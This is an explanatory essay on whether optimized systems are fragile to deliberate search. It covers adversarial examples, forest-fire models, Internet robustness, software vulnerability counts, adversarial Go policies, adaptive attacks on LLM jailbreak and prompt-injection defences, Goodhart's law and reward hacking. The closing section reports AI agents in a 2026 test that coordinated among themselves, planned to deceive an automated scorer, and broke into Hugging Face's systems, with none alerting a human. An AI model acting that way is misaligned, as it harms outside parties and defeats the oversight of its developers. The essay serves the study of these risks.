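An image classifier is a program trained to identify what a picture shows. Many classifiers cope reasonably well with random speckle but fail when someone deliberately makes a much smaller change, often too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and many found them baffling at first. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation based mostly on the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions.

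A classifier receives a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, so we can treat the picture as a point in 150,528-dimensional space. Gaussian noise changes each number by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of σ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of the change is close to σ × √150,528, or 388σ.

If the classifier is linear, the boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane, and only the component of the noise perpendicular to that plane affects whether the answer is right. That component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If 1 percent of noisy pictures fall on the wrong side, the plane, and so the nearest error, must be 2.33σ from the original picture, because a Gaussian number exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1 percent of the time. Typical noise moves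 the picture 388σ, about 167 times as far.

Random noise is so harmless because almost all of its length lies in directions that don't affect the answer, whereas an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does. Ford and colleagues show the effect of dimension with an example in which noise with σ = 0.1 causes a 1 percent error rate, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions, typical noise has a length of only 0.17, too short to reach the error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, it has a length of 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to the error.

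Reducing the error rate pushes the plane back surprisingly little. The distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate and Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. An error rate of one in a billion gives a distance of 6σ, and one in 10^100 gives only about 21σ. This is a geometric version of the earlier calculation about clean records. If a linear classifier handles a billion noisy copies of a picture without a mistake, we can be fairly confident that the plane is at least 5.8σ away, but the noise typically moved the picture 67 times that far.

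Real neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so the researchers tested how well the flat model describes them. For each test picture in CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified it 1 percent of the time. Then they searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, a method that repeatedly calculates which small change to each pixel value would most increase the network's mistake, and makes that change. Most pictures had errors at about the distance that the flat model predicts. The network that deviated most had been trained on adversarial examples, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

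In one case, random noise with a length of about 31 made an ImageNet network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle once in a thousand times. The flat model predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong answer counted, the search found one at 0.024, where the network labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. A flat model of a single mistake leaves out the attacker's other options.

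They also used a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier makes errors on a fraction μ of noisy pictures, at least half of all noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as the theorem allows. For an error rate of 1 percent, that distance is again 2.33σ. The theorem covers only noisy pictures and does not guarantee an error near the clean original. The evidence for errors there comes from the experiments.

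Finding these errors is a separate problem from explaining why they exist. Calculating the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Approximate search is good enough in practice because gradients are so informative. Several published defences, including ones that compress the picture or resize it at random, had worked by depriving the search of useful gradients. Ford and colleagues tested these defences in random noise, which needs no gradient, and found no improvement in the error rate. The defences had left the errors in place and only made them harder to find until someone searched another way.

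The account also has exceptions. Adversarial training protected one network for recognising handwritten digits against small changes but did not improve its performance in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped with both, but accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast fell from 85.7 percent to 55.3 percent.

The geometry also applies only to some systems. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that theories of this kind derive adversarial examples from ordinary errors in problems with many dimensions and concentrated data, in which random samples nearly all lie in a thin region, as Gaussian noise lies near a sphere. To extend them to a power grid or a parliament, one would have to show that the system has a great many independent directions, that an attacker can push on any combination of them with little effort, and that random disturbances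 already cause occasional failures. All three are true of images, but nobody has shown how to disturb a parliament by making tiny changes to many thousands of things at once.

### Forests with well-placed firebreaks

The classifiers' weaknesses were a by-product of training. In 1999, Carlson and Doyle proposed that any system optimized for high performance against known hazards tends to become vulnerable to unknown ones. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* demonstrates the idea with a deliberately simple model of a forest.

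The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each either empty or planted with a tree. A spark lands on one site. If that site has a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of sites that still have a tree afterwards, averaged over where the spark might land.

If the owner plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until about 59 percent of the sites are full. Beyond that density, patches join into one that spans the forest, and a single spark can burn most of it. To do better, the owner has to arrange the trees. Carlson and Doyle used a simple optimizer that starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always at the site that most increases the expected yield. Computing that yield requires knowing where sparks are likely, and in their example most land near one corner.

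The result is a forest of compact patches separated by firebreaks, with yields above 90 percent. The patches are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare, because a firebreak in a safe area would take the place of trees and save little. Big fires still occasionally happen when a spark lands in one of the large patches. Fire sizes follow a power law, so very large fires are much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

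The planned forest is also very sensitive to mistakes. If a single site in a firebreak has a tree on it, the fire crosses into the next patch. If sparks start falling evenly over the whole forest, large fires become more common than small ones, because sparks are more likely to land in large patches. A randomly planted forest has neither problem, but it performs about equally badly whatever the pattern of sparks.

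In a simplified layout, the owner divides the grid into sixteen square patches of 49 trees, with firebreaks one site wide between them. A spark burns at most 49 of the 784 trees. An arsonist who plants fifteen extra trees, each bridging a firebreak between two patches, can join all sixteen into one, and a single match then burns everything. A careless gardener would be somewhat less efficient but would still do a lot of damage. If he planted fifteen trees on empty sites at random, about ten would bridge a firebreak. The forest is therefore fragile to any kind of disturbance its planner left out, whether or not an enemy chooses it.

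Carlson and Doyle point out that the owner can accept a lower yield than the maximum and use the spare land for extra firebreaks, which protect against planting errors or several sparks at once. They compare this to the common engineering practice of backing off from peak performance. Whether an optimized system is fragile to surprises therefore depends partly on how much margin its owners left.

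Their real-world examples include power grids, living cells, and computer networks, which survive the loss of a router but are extremely sensitive to software bugs. One of the clearest is the flow of water through pipes. Water flows smoothly through a straight, polished pipe at a hundred times the speed that would make it turbulent in a rough, twisted one, but at that speed small vibrations or a little roughness on the wall can disrupt the flow.

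The model is easy to overuse. Carlson and Doyle write that it is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* later solved a version of it analytically and explained where the power laws come from, so they are not an accident of one small grid. But *Highly optimized tolerance and power laws in dense and sparse resource regimes* identifies a flaw in how the grid model represents the resources needed to stop a fire. As the grid becomes very large, firebreaks take up a vanishing share of the land, the yield approaches 100 percent for any pattern of sparks, and every fire becomes negligible, so the trade-off that made the model interesting disappears. For the forecast, the model is some evidence that efficient systems contain weaknesses where nobody thought to add protection. We cannot use it to locate those weaknesses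 or estimate how large the failures would be.

### The Internet's missing hubs

Albert-László Barabási and his colleagues thought they had found one such weakness in the Internet. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, links join pairs of nodes at random, so most nodes have about the same number of links. The second, called scale-free, grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs.

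Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links, with a random network, in which most nodes have about the same number. They removed nodes either at random, to imitate accidents, or starting with the most linked, to imitate an attack, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. Removing 5 percent of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change this length, because most nodes have few links and accidents rarely hit a hub. Removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled it. In the random network, the two methods had almost the same effect, because that network has no hubs.

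They also recorded how many nodes they had to remove before the network broke into small fragments. They ran the same tests on a 6,209-node map of the Internet and a sample of 325,729 web pages.

| Network | Nodes removed at random | Most connected nodes removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | breaks up at about 28% | breaks up at about 28% |
| Scale-free network | no clear break-up until about 75% | breaks up at about 18% |
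| Internet map | large cluster persists at high rates | breaks up at about 3% |
| Sample of the web | large cluster persists at high rates | breaks up at about 6.7% |

On the Internet map, 3 percent is fewer than 200 nodes. About 0.33 percent of the Internet's routers, the machines that pass data along, were out of order at any time. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* reports a similar contrast in food webs, where links join each species to those it eats. These webs fragment after losing about 95 percent of their species at random, but after losing only about 20 percent if the most connected go first.

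This looks like good support for the argument from fragility. The network had survived constant accidents, but an attacker could find its weak points just by counting links and starting with the most connected nodes.

Five years later, Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, checked the claim against the physical network of routers and cables and found that the predicted hubs do not exist. Their main example was Abilene, an American academic network that published exact specifications of its equipment. Its core consisted of routers in eleven cities, joined by a few very fast links. Routers with many links appeared only at the edge, where they connected local users.

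Routers are arranged this way because of hardware limits and the cost of cable. A router can handle only so much data per second, and it can divide that capacity among many slow links or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so operators combine the traffic of many users near the edge of the network and send it over a few fast lines. A central hub with hundreds of links would be a bottleneck, so a competent operator would not build one.

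Doyle and colleagues then designed two small networks with exactly the same distribution of links per node. In the first, the hubs, or highly connected nodes, were in the middle, as the scale-free theory predicts. In the second, they were at the edge, as in Abilene. The second could carry more than a hundred times as much traffic. When the researchers deleted the most damaging routers one after another, the first network collapsed quickly, while the second lost capacity gradually. Even after substantial damage, the second carried more traffic than the first had when intact.

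So an attack could succeed on one network and fail on another with the same number of links per node, and the scale-free argument used only those link counts. Well-designed networks are so rare among networks with the same link counts that a theory based on random construction would practically never produce one. Later simulations of attacks on Internet maps, in *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology*, also found that link counts alone do not determine a network's robustness.

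Doyle and colleagues refuted the claim about routers, but the map that Albert and his colleagues tested was of the Internet's domains, where each node is a whole network belonging to an organisation such as an Internet provider. The calculation remains valid for that map, although removing a node from it means shutting down an organisation's entire network, which is much harder than breaking one machine. The two networks are often confused. *Towards attack tolerant networks*, written 18 years after the original experiments, still credits them with showing that the router network is vulnerable to targeted attacks.

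Doyle and colleagues did not conclude that the Internet is safe. Its designers expected machines to disappear, so the network routes traffic around any that do, whether an accident or an attacker removed them. It is far less robust to machines that stay connected and misbehave, which the researchers describe as "failing on". Worms, viruses, spam and floods of bogus traffic all use the same mechanisms that normally keep the network running. The Internet therefore has a serious weakness to attackers, but not the one that people predicted from a map of its connections.

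## What deliberate search finds in software and trained models

If the argument from fragility's premises of existence and search hold anywhere, they should hold in software. Programs accept so many possible inputs that people are unlikely to find many of the flaws by chance, companies and governments pay people to look for them, and public databases record much of what those people find. These databases also provide some evidence about whether searchers eventually run out of weaknesses to find.

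### Sparse and dense vulnerabilities

A government that discovers a flaw in widely used software can report it to the maker or keep it for spying. Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, argues that the choice depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each repair removes a noticeable share of them, and people can find and fix most of the rest, but if they are plentiful, a repair makes little difference because another flaw is always there. Schneier thought they seemed plentiful.

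Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding any given flaw within a year, and needs only one to get in. If a program has ten flaws, his chance of getting in is 65 percent, and fixing five of them lowers it to 41 percent. If the program has a hundred flaws, his chance is above 99.99 percent, and it stays above 99.99 percent after five are fixed.

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues that modern software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. He calls them "dense", a mathematical term for an ordered set in which another element always lies between any two, as with fractions. He starts from Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. Having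 no vulnerabilities is such a property, so no general method can certify that a program has none.

This argument proves less than Spring wants. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints the number 7 has no flaws. Spring also accepts that tools exist for checking specific properties in specific types of systems. The theorem implies that we often can't confirm that a list of flaws is complete, but it doesn't establish how many flaws any real program has.

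*Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016), a post on the computer security blog Errata Security, proposes a third possibility, that flaws are sparse within heavily researched projects, such as the Chrome browser or the encryption library OpenSSL, so fixing them there does improve security. But the world has an enormous amount of code, and new code keeps adding flaws. On this view, a defender could make one program safe and still be unable to make all software safe.

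### Whether the reports dry up

If a program's flaws are sparse, they should become harder to find as people fix them, so reports should become rarer as the program ages. In the simplest model, each remaining flaw has the same chance of discovery in any month, so reports decline exponentially. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this decline in the May 2003 version of a vulnerability database kept by NIST, the American standards agency.

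He first followed Windows NT 4.0 (111 known flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39), all released between 1996 and 2000. None showed a statistically reliable decline in flaw reports when he fitted a trend, and the reports for Windows NT were so irregular that his software could not fit an exponential curve to them. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the code. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear downward trend.

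When Rescorla pooled all the flaws regardless of year, he found a decline, but he thought much of it was an artefact. The database ended in 2003, so a program released in 2000 could not yet have any five-year-old flaws in it, and old flaws were bound to look rare. The pooled curve implies that about half of the flaws are found within 2.8 years, though Rescorla's own text gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another. He treated the pooled curve as the best case for depletion and concluded that the data did not rule out zero depletion.

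That is weaker than showing that flaws are dense. For FreeBSD, the best-fitting curve showed reports halving about every two years, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate. With 39 flaws, Rescorla could not have distinguished fairly rapid depletion from no depletion.

*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, examined a single system with much better records, the operating system OpenBSD. OpenBSD's developers had long given priority to security, and every change to its code was public. The study traced each flaw reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back to the version that introduced it. Of 140 flaws, 87 (62 percent) were already in the first version studied. That is about the share one would expect, since at least 61 percent of the lines in the final version had not changed since the first.

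Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The researchers fitted seven statistical models and found one that predicted the data acceptably. In that model, the time between reports of original flaws rose from about 20 days at the start of the study to about 42 days at the end, by which time searchers had found 67.6 percent of them. That would mean there were about 129 original flaws, with some 40 still unfound. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had used less data and predicted a faster decline that began sooner.

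Geer (2015), in *For Good Measure*, suggests a cruder estimate, based on a method for counting frogs. If you remove 78 frogs from a pond on the first day and 57 on the second, with equal effort, the drop implies that each day's catch is about 27 percent of the frogs present, so the pond began with about 290. The same arithmetic, applied to the two halves of the OpenBSD study, gives about 112 original flaws, of which about 25 were still undiscovered. Both methods suggest that searchers were using up the supply of flaws, though slowly. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the flaws that turned up.

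The frog method only works if the catcher tries equally hard each day, and nobody recorded how hard people searched OpenBSD. If half as many people had been looking in the second half of the study, reports would have halved even if the supply of flaws had not shrunk. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this problem. They also found that the code added in version 2.4 had the most reported flaws per line, nearly four times the rate in the original code. That version introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, which may simply have attracted more people looking for flaws.

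In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could leak websites' private keys. According to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), by the end of 2016 the project was making three times as many code changes per month, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL's list of known flaws had been short mainly because few people were looking.

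*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, but newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code. This fits Errata Security's view fairly well, since a project can fix its old flaws while new code adds others.

### How long secret flaws survive

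Public reports leave out flaws that their finders keep secret. RAND, an American research organisation, got rare access to a collection of these for its report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). The report covers more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly released fix. The exploits came from a group the report calls BUSBY, whose researchers find flaws and write exploits for them. Over half of the flaws were still unknown to the public when the study ended.

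After BUSBY found a flaw, the flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average (uncertainty range 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter lasted less than eighteen months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart tested whether features such as the platform, the type of flaw, or public source code predicted how long they lasted. None stood out, though the sample may have been too small to show an effect. The Intercept (2017) reported that developers fixed severe flaws no faster than minor ones.

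Developers also sometimes removed a flaw they didn't know about while rewriting part of a program for other reasons, although the exploit still worked on older versions. Other flaws were what Ablon and Bogart call "immortal", because the vendor no longer updated the products that contained them.

Their other main result is that outsiders seldom discovered and disclosed the same flaw. The rate depends on how often the owner checks the collection and discards flaws that have become public. With yearly checks, a median of 5.76 percent had become public since the last check. With checks every 90 days, the median was 0.87 percent. When they treated the whole fourteen years as one interval, the figure was 40 percent.

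Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a good objection to using these figures to estimate the risk from spies. The study counts only discoveries that became public, whereas an enemy intelligence agency that found the same flaw would keep it secret. The article also calls the data set small and potentially idiosyncratic.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap, estimating that people rediscover 12.7 percent of vulnerabilities, with 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. One reason for the gap between the studies may be that private groups search differently from public ones. Ablon and Bogart note that flaws found by fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program huge numbers of test inputs, are often different from those that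 people find by hand.

A low rate of rediscovery could mean that flaws are dense, but Ablon and Bogart point out that it could also mean flaws are very hard to find, and that both could be true. If every flaw were equally easy to find, and outsiders found 5.76 percent of BUSBY's flaws each year, they would presumably find about the same share of all flaws, so the total would be about seventeen times what they find in a year.

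### Dense for one searcher and sparse for another

Flaws differ greatly in how hard they are to find, so it is difficult to infer their number from the rate of reports. If a program has 100 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones, and searchers find half of the remaining easy flaws and 1% of the remaining hard ones each year, they will report 60 flaws in the first year, about 35 in the second and about 11 in the sixth. The program will appear to its developers to be approaching safety because reports are falling. The frog method, applied to the first two years, gives a total of about 140 flaws, but the program started with 1,100.

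After five years, about 950 hard flaws remain. A new searcher who could find 30 percent of them in a year would report about 285 in her first year. Flaws in the same program would be dense for her, though they were sparse in practice for the old searchers, who could work for years and find very few.

These numbers are made up, but the real measurements are compatible with such a mixture. Reports from OpenBSD fell, while the flaws in RAND's collection typically lasted for years. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate that well-written code has three to six defects per thousand lines. At that rate, the roughly ten million lines of original OpenBSD code would have had 30,000 to 60,000 defects, compared with 87 reported vulnerabilities. Most defects don't affect security, but if one in a hundred did, several hundred vulnerabilities would have remained.

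People did the searching in all these studies, using tools available between about 1996 and 2020. AI systems now search for flaws too. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program. The agent started from recent changes to the code and looked for flaws similar to one that developers had already fixed. SQLite's developers fixed the new flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. The case shows that defenders can use AI to search too, but one early success is weak evidence of how many such flaws exist.

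Finding a flaw is also only part of breaking in. Some vulnerabilities have no useful exploit, for example because an attacker can't make the program run the faulty code. When BUSBY's researchers had an exploitable flaw, they usually built a working exploit quickly, in a median of 22 days, although the longest took 955. OpenBSD's developers made exploits harder to build by adding protections against corrupted memory and randomising where programs store their data. These measures reduce what an attacker can do with a flaw, so a program can become safer even if its number of flaws stays the same.

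Software strongly supports the fragility argument's premise that flaws exist. Searchers kept finding serious flaws in OpenBSD for years, though its developers had audited it extensively before the study began. There is also good evidence for the premise that deliberate search finds flaws, though searchers usually find some and miss others. Whether the total is 1,100 or infinite matters little to an attacker, who needs only one flaw, but it matters a great deal to a defender trying to remove them all.

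### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Weaknesses in trained models differ from software bugs in how developers fix them. A programmer who finds a bug can usually find the faulty lines and rewrite them, but nobody wrote the millions of numbers inside a neural network by hand. So developers generally have to train the model again and then test whether the weakness is gone.

The best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

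Human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into a rare kind of position in which KataGo made a serious blunder, typically treating a large ring of its own stones as safe when it wasn't. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents, including world champions, did not show how it would do in these positions, because ordinary opponents almost never steer towards them.

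The attack on KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against. Human experts learned the method too, and used it to beat top programs without help from a computer. The programs had been trained in similar ways and shared the same weakness, which makes this a small example of correlated failure.

Developers then tried to remove the weakness through training. Tom Tseng, Gleave, Wang and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first added hand-made examples of the dangerous positions to KataGo's training. The second alternated for several rounds between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The third used a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs withstood the attacks already known, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically against it.

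Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring-shaped position, so they look like a very large number of instances of one fault rather than many unrelated bugs. Each round of training fixed the instances KataGo had trained on but left the cause in place. A defence that generalised properly might therefore fix many attacks at once, though none of the three did.

Go should be an easy place to achieve robustness, because the rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and the programs learn by playing against opponents who are trying to win. But the attacker had an advantage that few real attackers have: it could play as many practice games as it needed against a fixed copy of KataGo, and lose them without consequence. The experiments are strong evidence that a system can have great average ability and still fail severely in ways that are easy to exploit, but they are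 much weaker evidence about targets that an attacker cannot copy.

Language models show a similar pattern when the attacker adapts to the defence. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve recent defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). These were meant to stop users from talking a model out of its rules, or to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the text it was reading. Most had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks tailored to each defence got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. The original tests had typically used a fixed set of known attacks, or automated searches too weak to find new ones.

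## Whether the optimizer has to be an enemy

BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws so they could write exploits, and Wang and his colleagues trained their Go program solely to beat KataGo. A company that builds an AI system to write software does not give it a task like these, so the premise of aim, that the system's goals would lead it to use the weaknesses it finds, needs separate support.

In his dialogue for MIRI, Yudkowsky replies that the optimizer need not be hostile, because "the optimization part" matters more than the adversary. Anything that selects strongly for an outcome can reach states that chance practically never would, like the bad inputs in the one-kilobyte example. An evolutionary algorithm that designs circuits, for instance, has no hostile intent, but it may still settle on a circuit that works in a way no engineer planned.

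Yudkowsky concludes from this that AI developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something. A developer who forbids dangerous methods one by one has to foresee all of them, while one who allows only methods that an operator has approved does not. Yudkowsky even says that a system that would harm its makers if it suddenly gained enormous power is already "in some sense trying to hurt you" and fails only because it is too weak.

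The point about selection is correct, but it doesn't establish the premise of aim. Selecting the best of a million cake recipes may produce a very strange cake, but it doesn't threaten bank security. Selection favors exploiting weaknesses in outside systems only if doing so improves the score, so the argument depends on how often that happens.

### How measures fail under pressure

Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 observation by Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimize hard for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this can happen.

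The regressional variant arises because measures are imperfect, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This variant is the easiest to deal with, because we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to discount the score. If half of the variation in test scores is luck, an employer should expect a candidate who scores 20 points above average to be only about 10 points better than average.

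In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, a program that learns to predict how good an answer is. If informative answers tend to be long, the program may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

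In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among houseplants that get between a few drops and half a litre of water a week, those that get more may be healthier, but an owner who concludes that more water is always better will drown them. This failure is harder to anticipate than bad luck in a test, because the relationship can change sharply outside the observed range.

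The adversarial variant requires another agent whose goals differ from those of whoever relies on the measure. Suppose a search engine ranks websites by how many other sites link to them. This works reasonably well until the owner of a worthless site sets up hundreds of other sites that link to it.

Only this last variant needs an opponent. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes the regressional and extremal variants as mistakes of over-optimization, which developers could in principle avoid, though it still treats AI as a reason for worry. But a search can exploit a flaw without anyone intending it. Suppose a company uses a program to score website designs. The designs' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the score normally equals the quality, but for one design in 10,000 a bug adds a bonus of up to a million points. If the company scores ten designs and keeps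 the winner, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the bug affects none of them, and the winner's quality will average about 9. If it scores a million designs, about a hundred will have the bonus. The one with the largest bonus will almost certainly win, and its quality will average 5, the same as a design picked at random.

Searching a hundred thousand times as many designs made the result much worse. If the bug affected only designs with quality below 1, the larger search would do even worse than picking at random.

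With other kinds of error, more searching can keep helping. If quality and error both followed bell curves of the same width, the best-scoring design out of ten would be about 1.1 standard deviations above average in quality, and the best out of a million about 3.4. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how likely very large gaps are. Long tails make Goodhart's law more likely to hold. They call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

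A security flaw in a scoring program creates the dangerous kind of gap, since it can give a worthless answer full marks. A capable enough system could also look for such flaws deliberately, which would make the system being trained the adversary. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) describes experiments that probably included none of this, because the models were not powerful enough to manipulate their scores. The paper describes it as entirely plausible that later models will be, in which case its results might no longer apply.

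### Pope's objection

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put his estimate of AI doom at around 5 percent, argued that Yudkowsky was wrong to apply the security mindset to training AI systems. He said that most fields are not like computer security, and that machine learning has so many strange results of its own that intuitions from any other field are a poor guide. He added that the mindset would be a terrible way to raise children to have good values, and that children are the only known case of a general intelligence acquiring values.

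His central reason is that training usually has no intelligence plotting against it. If a security filter stops 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will learn which ones get through and use only those, so the filter will soon stop almost none. But if a training method produces an AI with acceptable values 99 percent of the time, gradient descent will not change its tendencies to defeat the method, so the method will work as well next time.

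Pope accepts that adversaries appear once a company releases a model, because some users try to trick it into breaking its rules. But those users, not the model, search for the rare inputs that would make it misbehave. Pope notes that ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards such inputs.

Pope also didn't think that good values require perfect resistance to attack. Enough pain, hunger and exhaustion would make even the most moral human act badly, but we don't conclude that all humans have bad values. He thought the important question was whether a system steers towards or away from inputs that break its values. People try to avoid being tortured into doing wrong, and an AI that wanted to keep its values would try to protect itself too. He thought that such an AI would be far easier to create than one that no attack could corrupt, and that the chatbots of 2023 already had weak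 preferences of this kind.

Pope also disputed that training a system to score well makes it want a high score. Water flows downhill, which lowers its gravitational potential energy, but it doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower still. Similarly, a language model predicts text, but Pope saw no sign that it wants to make text easier to predict. He argued more generally that rewards shape how an agent thinks, and that a realistic agent does not simply seek to maximise its reward.

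Pope concedes that a sufficiently bad failure of training would create an adversary, the misaligned AI itself, and that people would then need the security mindset to deal with it. But he argues that the possibility of such an AI does not make the training that precedes it a contest. He therefore wants researchers to aim for methods that don't produce hostile systems. Yudkowsky wants that too, but thinks it is much harder to achieve.

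One critic who debated this with Pope agreed that training itself is not "thinking back". But he saw training as a search through possible programs for one that scores well, and he thought the program it finds may well think back. He also thought that few choices of training data and reward lead to an AI with good values, so a developer needs the security mindset before training starts, when choosing what to reward. He doubted that methods which work on systems that do not think about them would keep working on systems that do.

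Pope is right to distinguish a filter from a training method. The defences that Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues broke failed because the attackers adapted, and gradient descent does not adapt in that way. But 99 percent may not be good enough. If developers trained fifty powerful systems, each with an independent 1 percent chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one turning out badly would be about 39 percent. Pope thinks developers could do much better by training several systems and having them check one another. The more the systems share the same faults, as the seven encryption keys on one disk did, the less this would help.

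The 99 percent success rate also has to hold in the situations that matter. Developers can measure how often a method works only in situations they can observe, and a system may behave well there because it has no incentive to do otherwise. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, and it can occur even if the system isn't working against the developers. Pope's argument removes one reason to expect training to fail, but it does not show that training will succeed in untested conditions.

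### Agents that attacked to pass a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. With OpenAI's permission, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

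OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program using one specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken into this way, which was unintended. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them, including many with impossible tasks, found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it.

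They did not simply submit these answers, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. So hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. About 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, hoping its systems held information about how the scoring worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not set up the check the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

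To find out why agents joined, the investigators had an AI model analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Agents could have several motives, and when the model picked a main one for each, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

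These numbers are rough. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and the model that did the analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was also running about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. Even so, the general picture of the motives fits what the agents did, since much of their other work also went into deceiving the scorer.

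None of this required ill will towards Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in his summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to data, but another vetoed this because it would amount to manipulating a real person. An agent that could have shut down or deleted some of Hugging Face's machines held back for ethical reasons, though it kept using access it had no right to.

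Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

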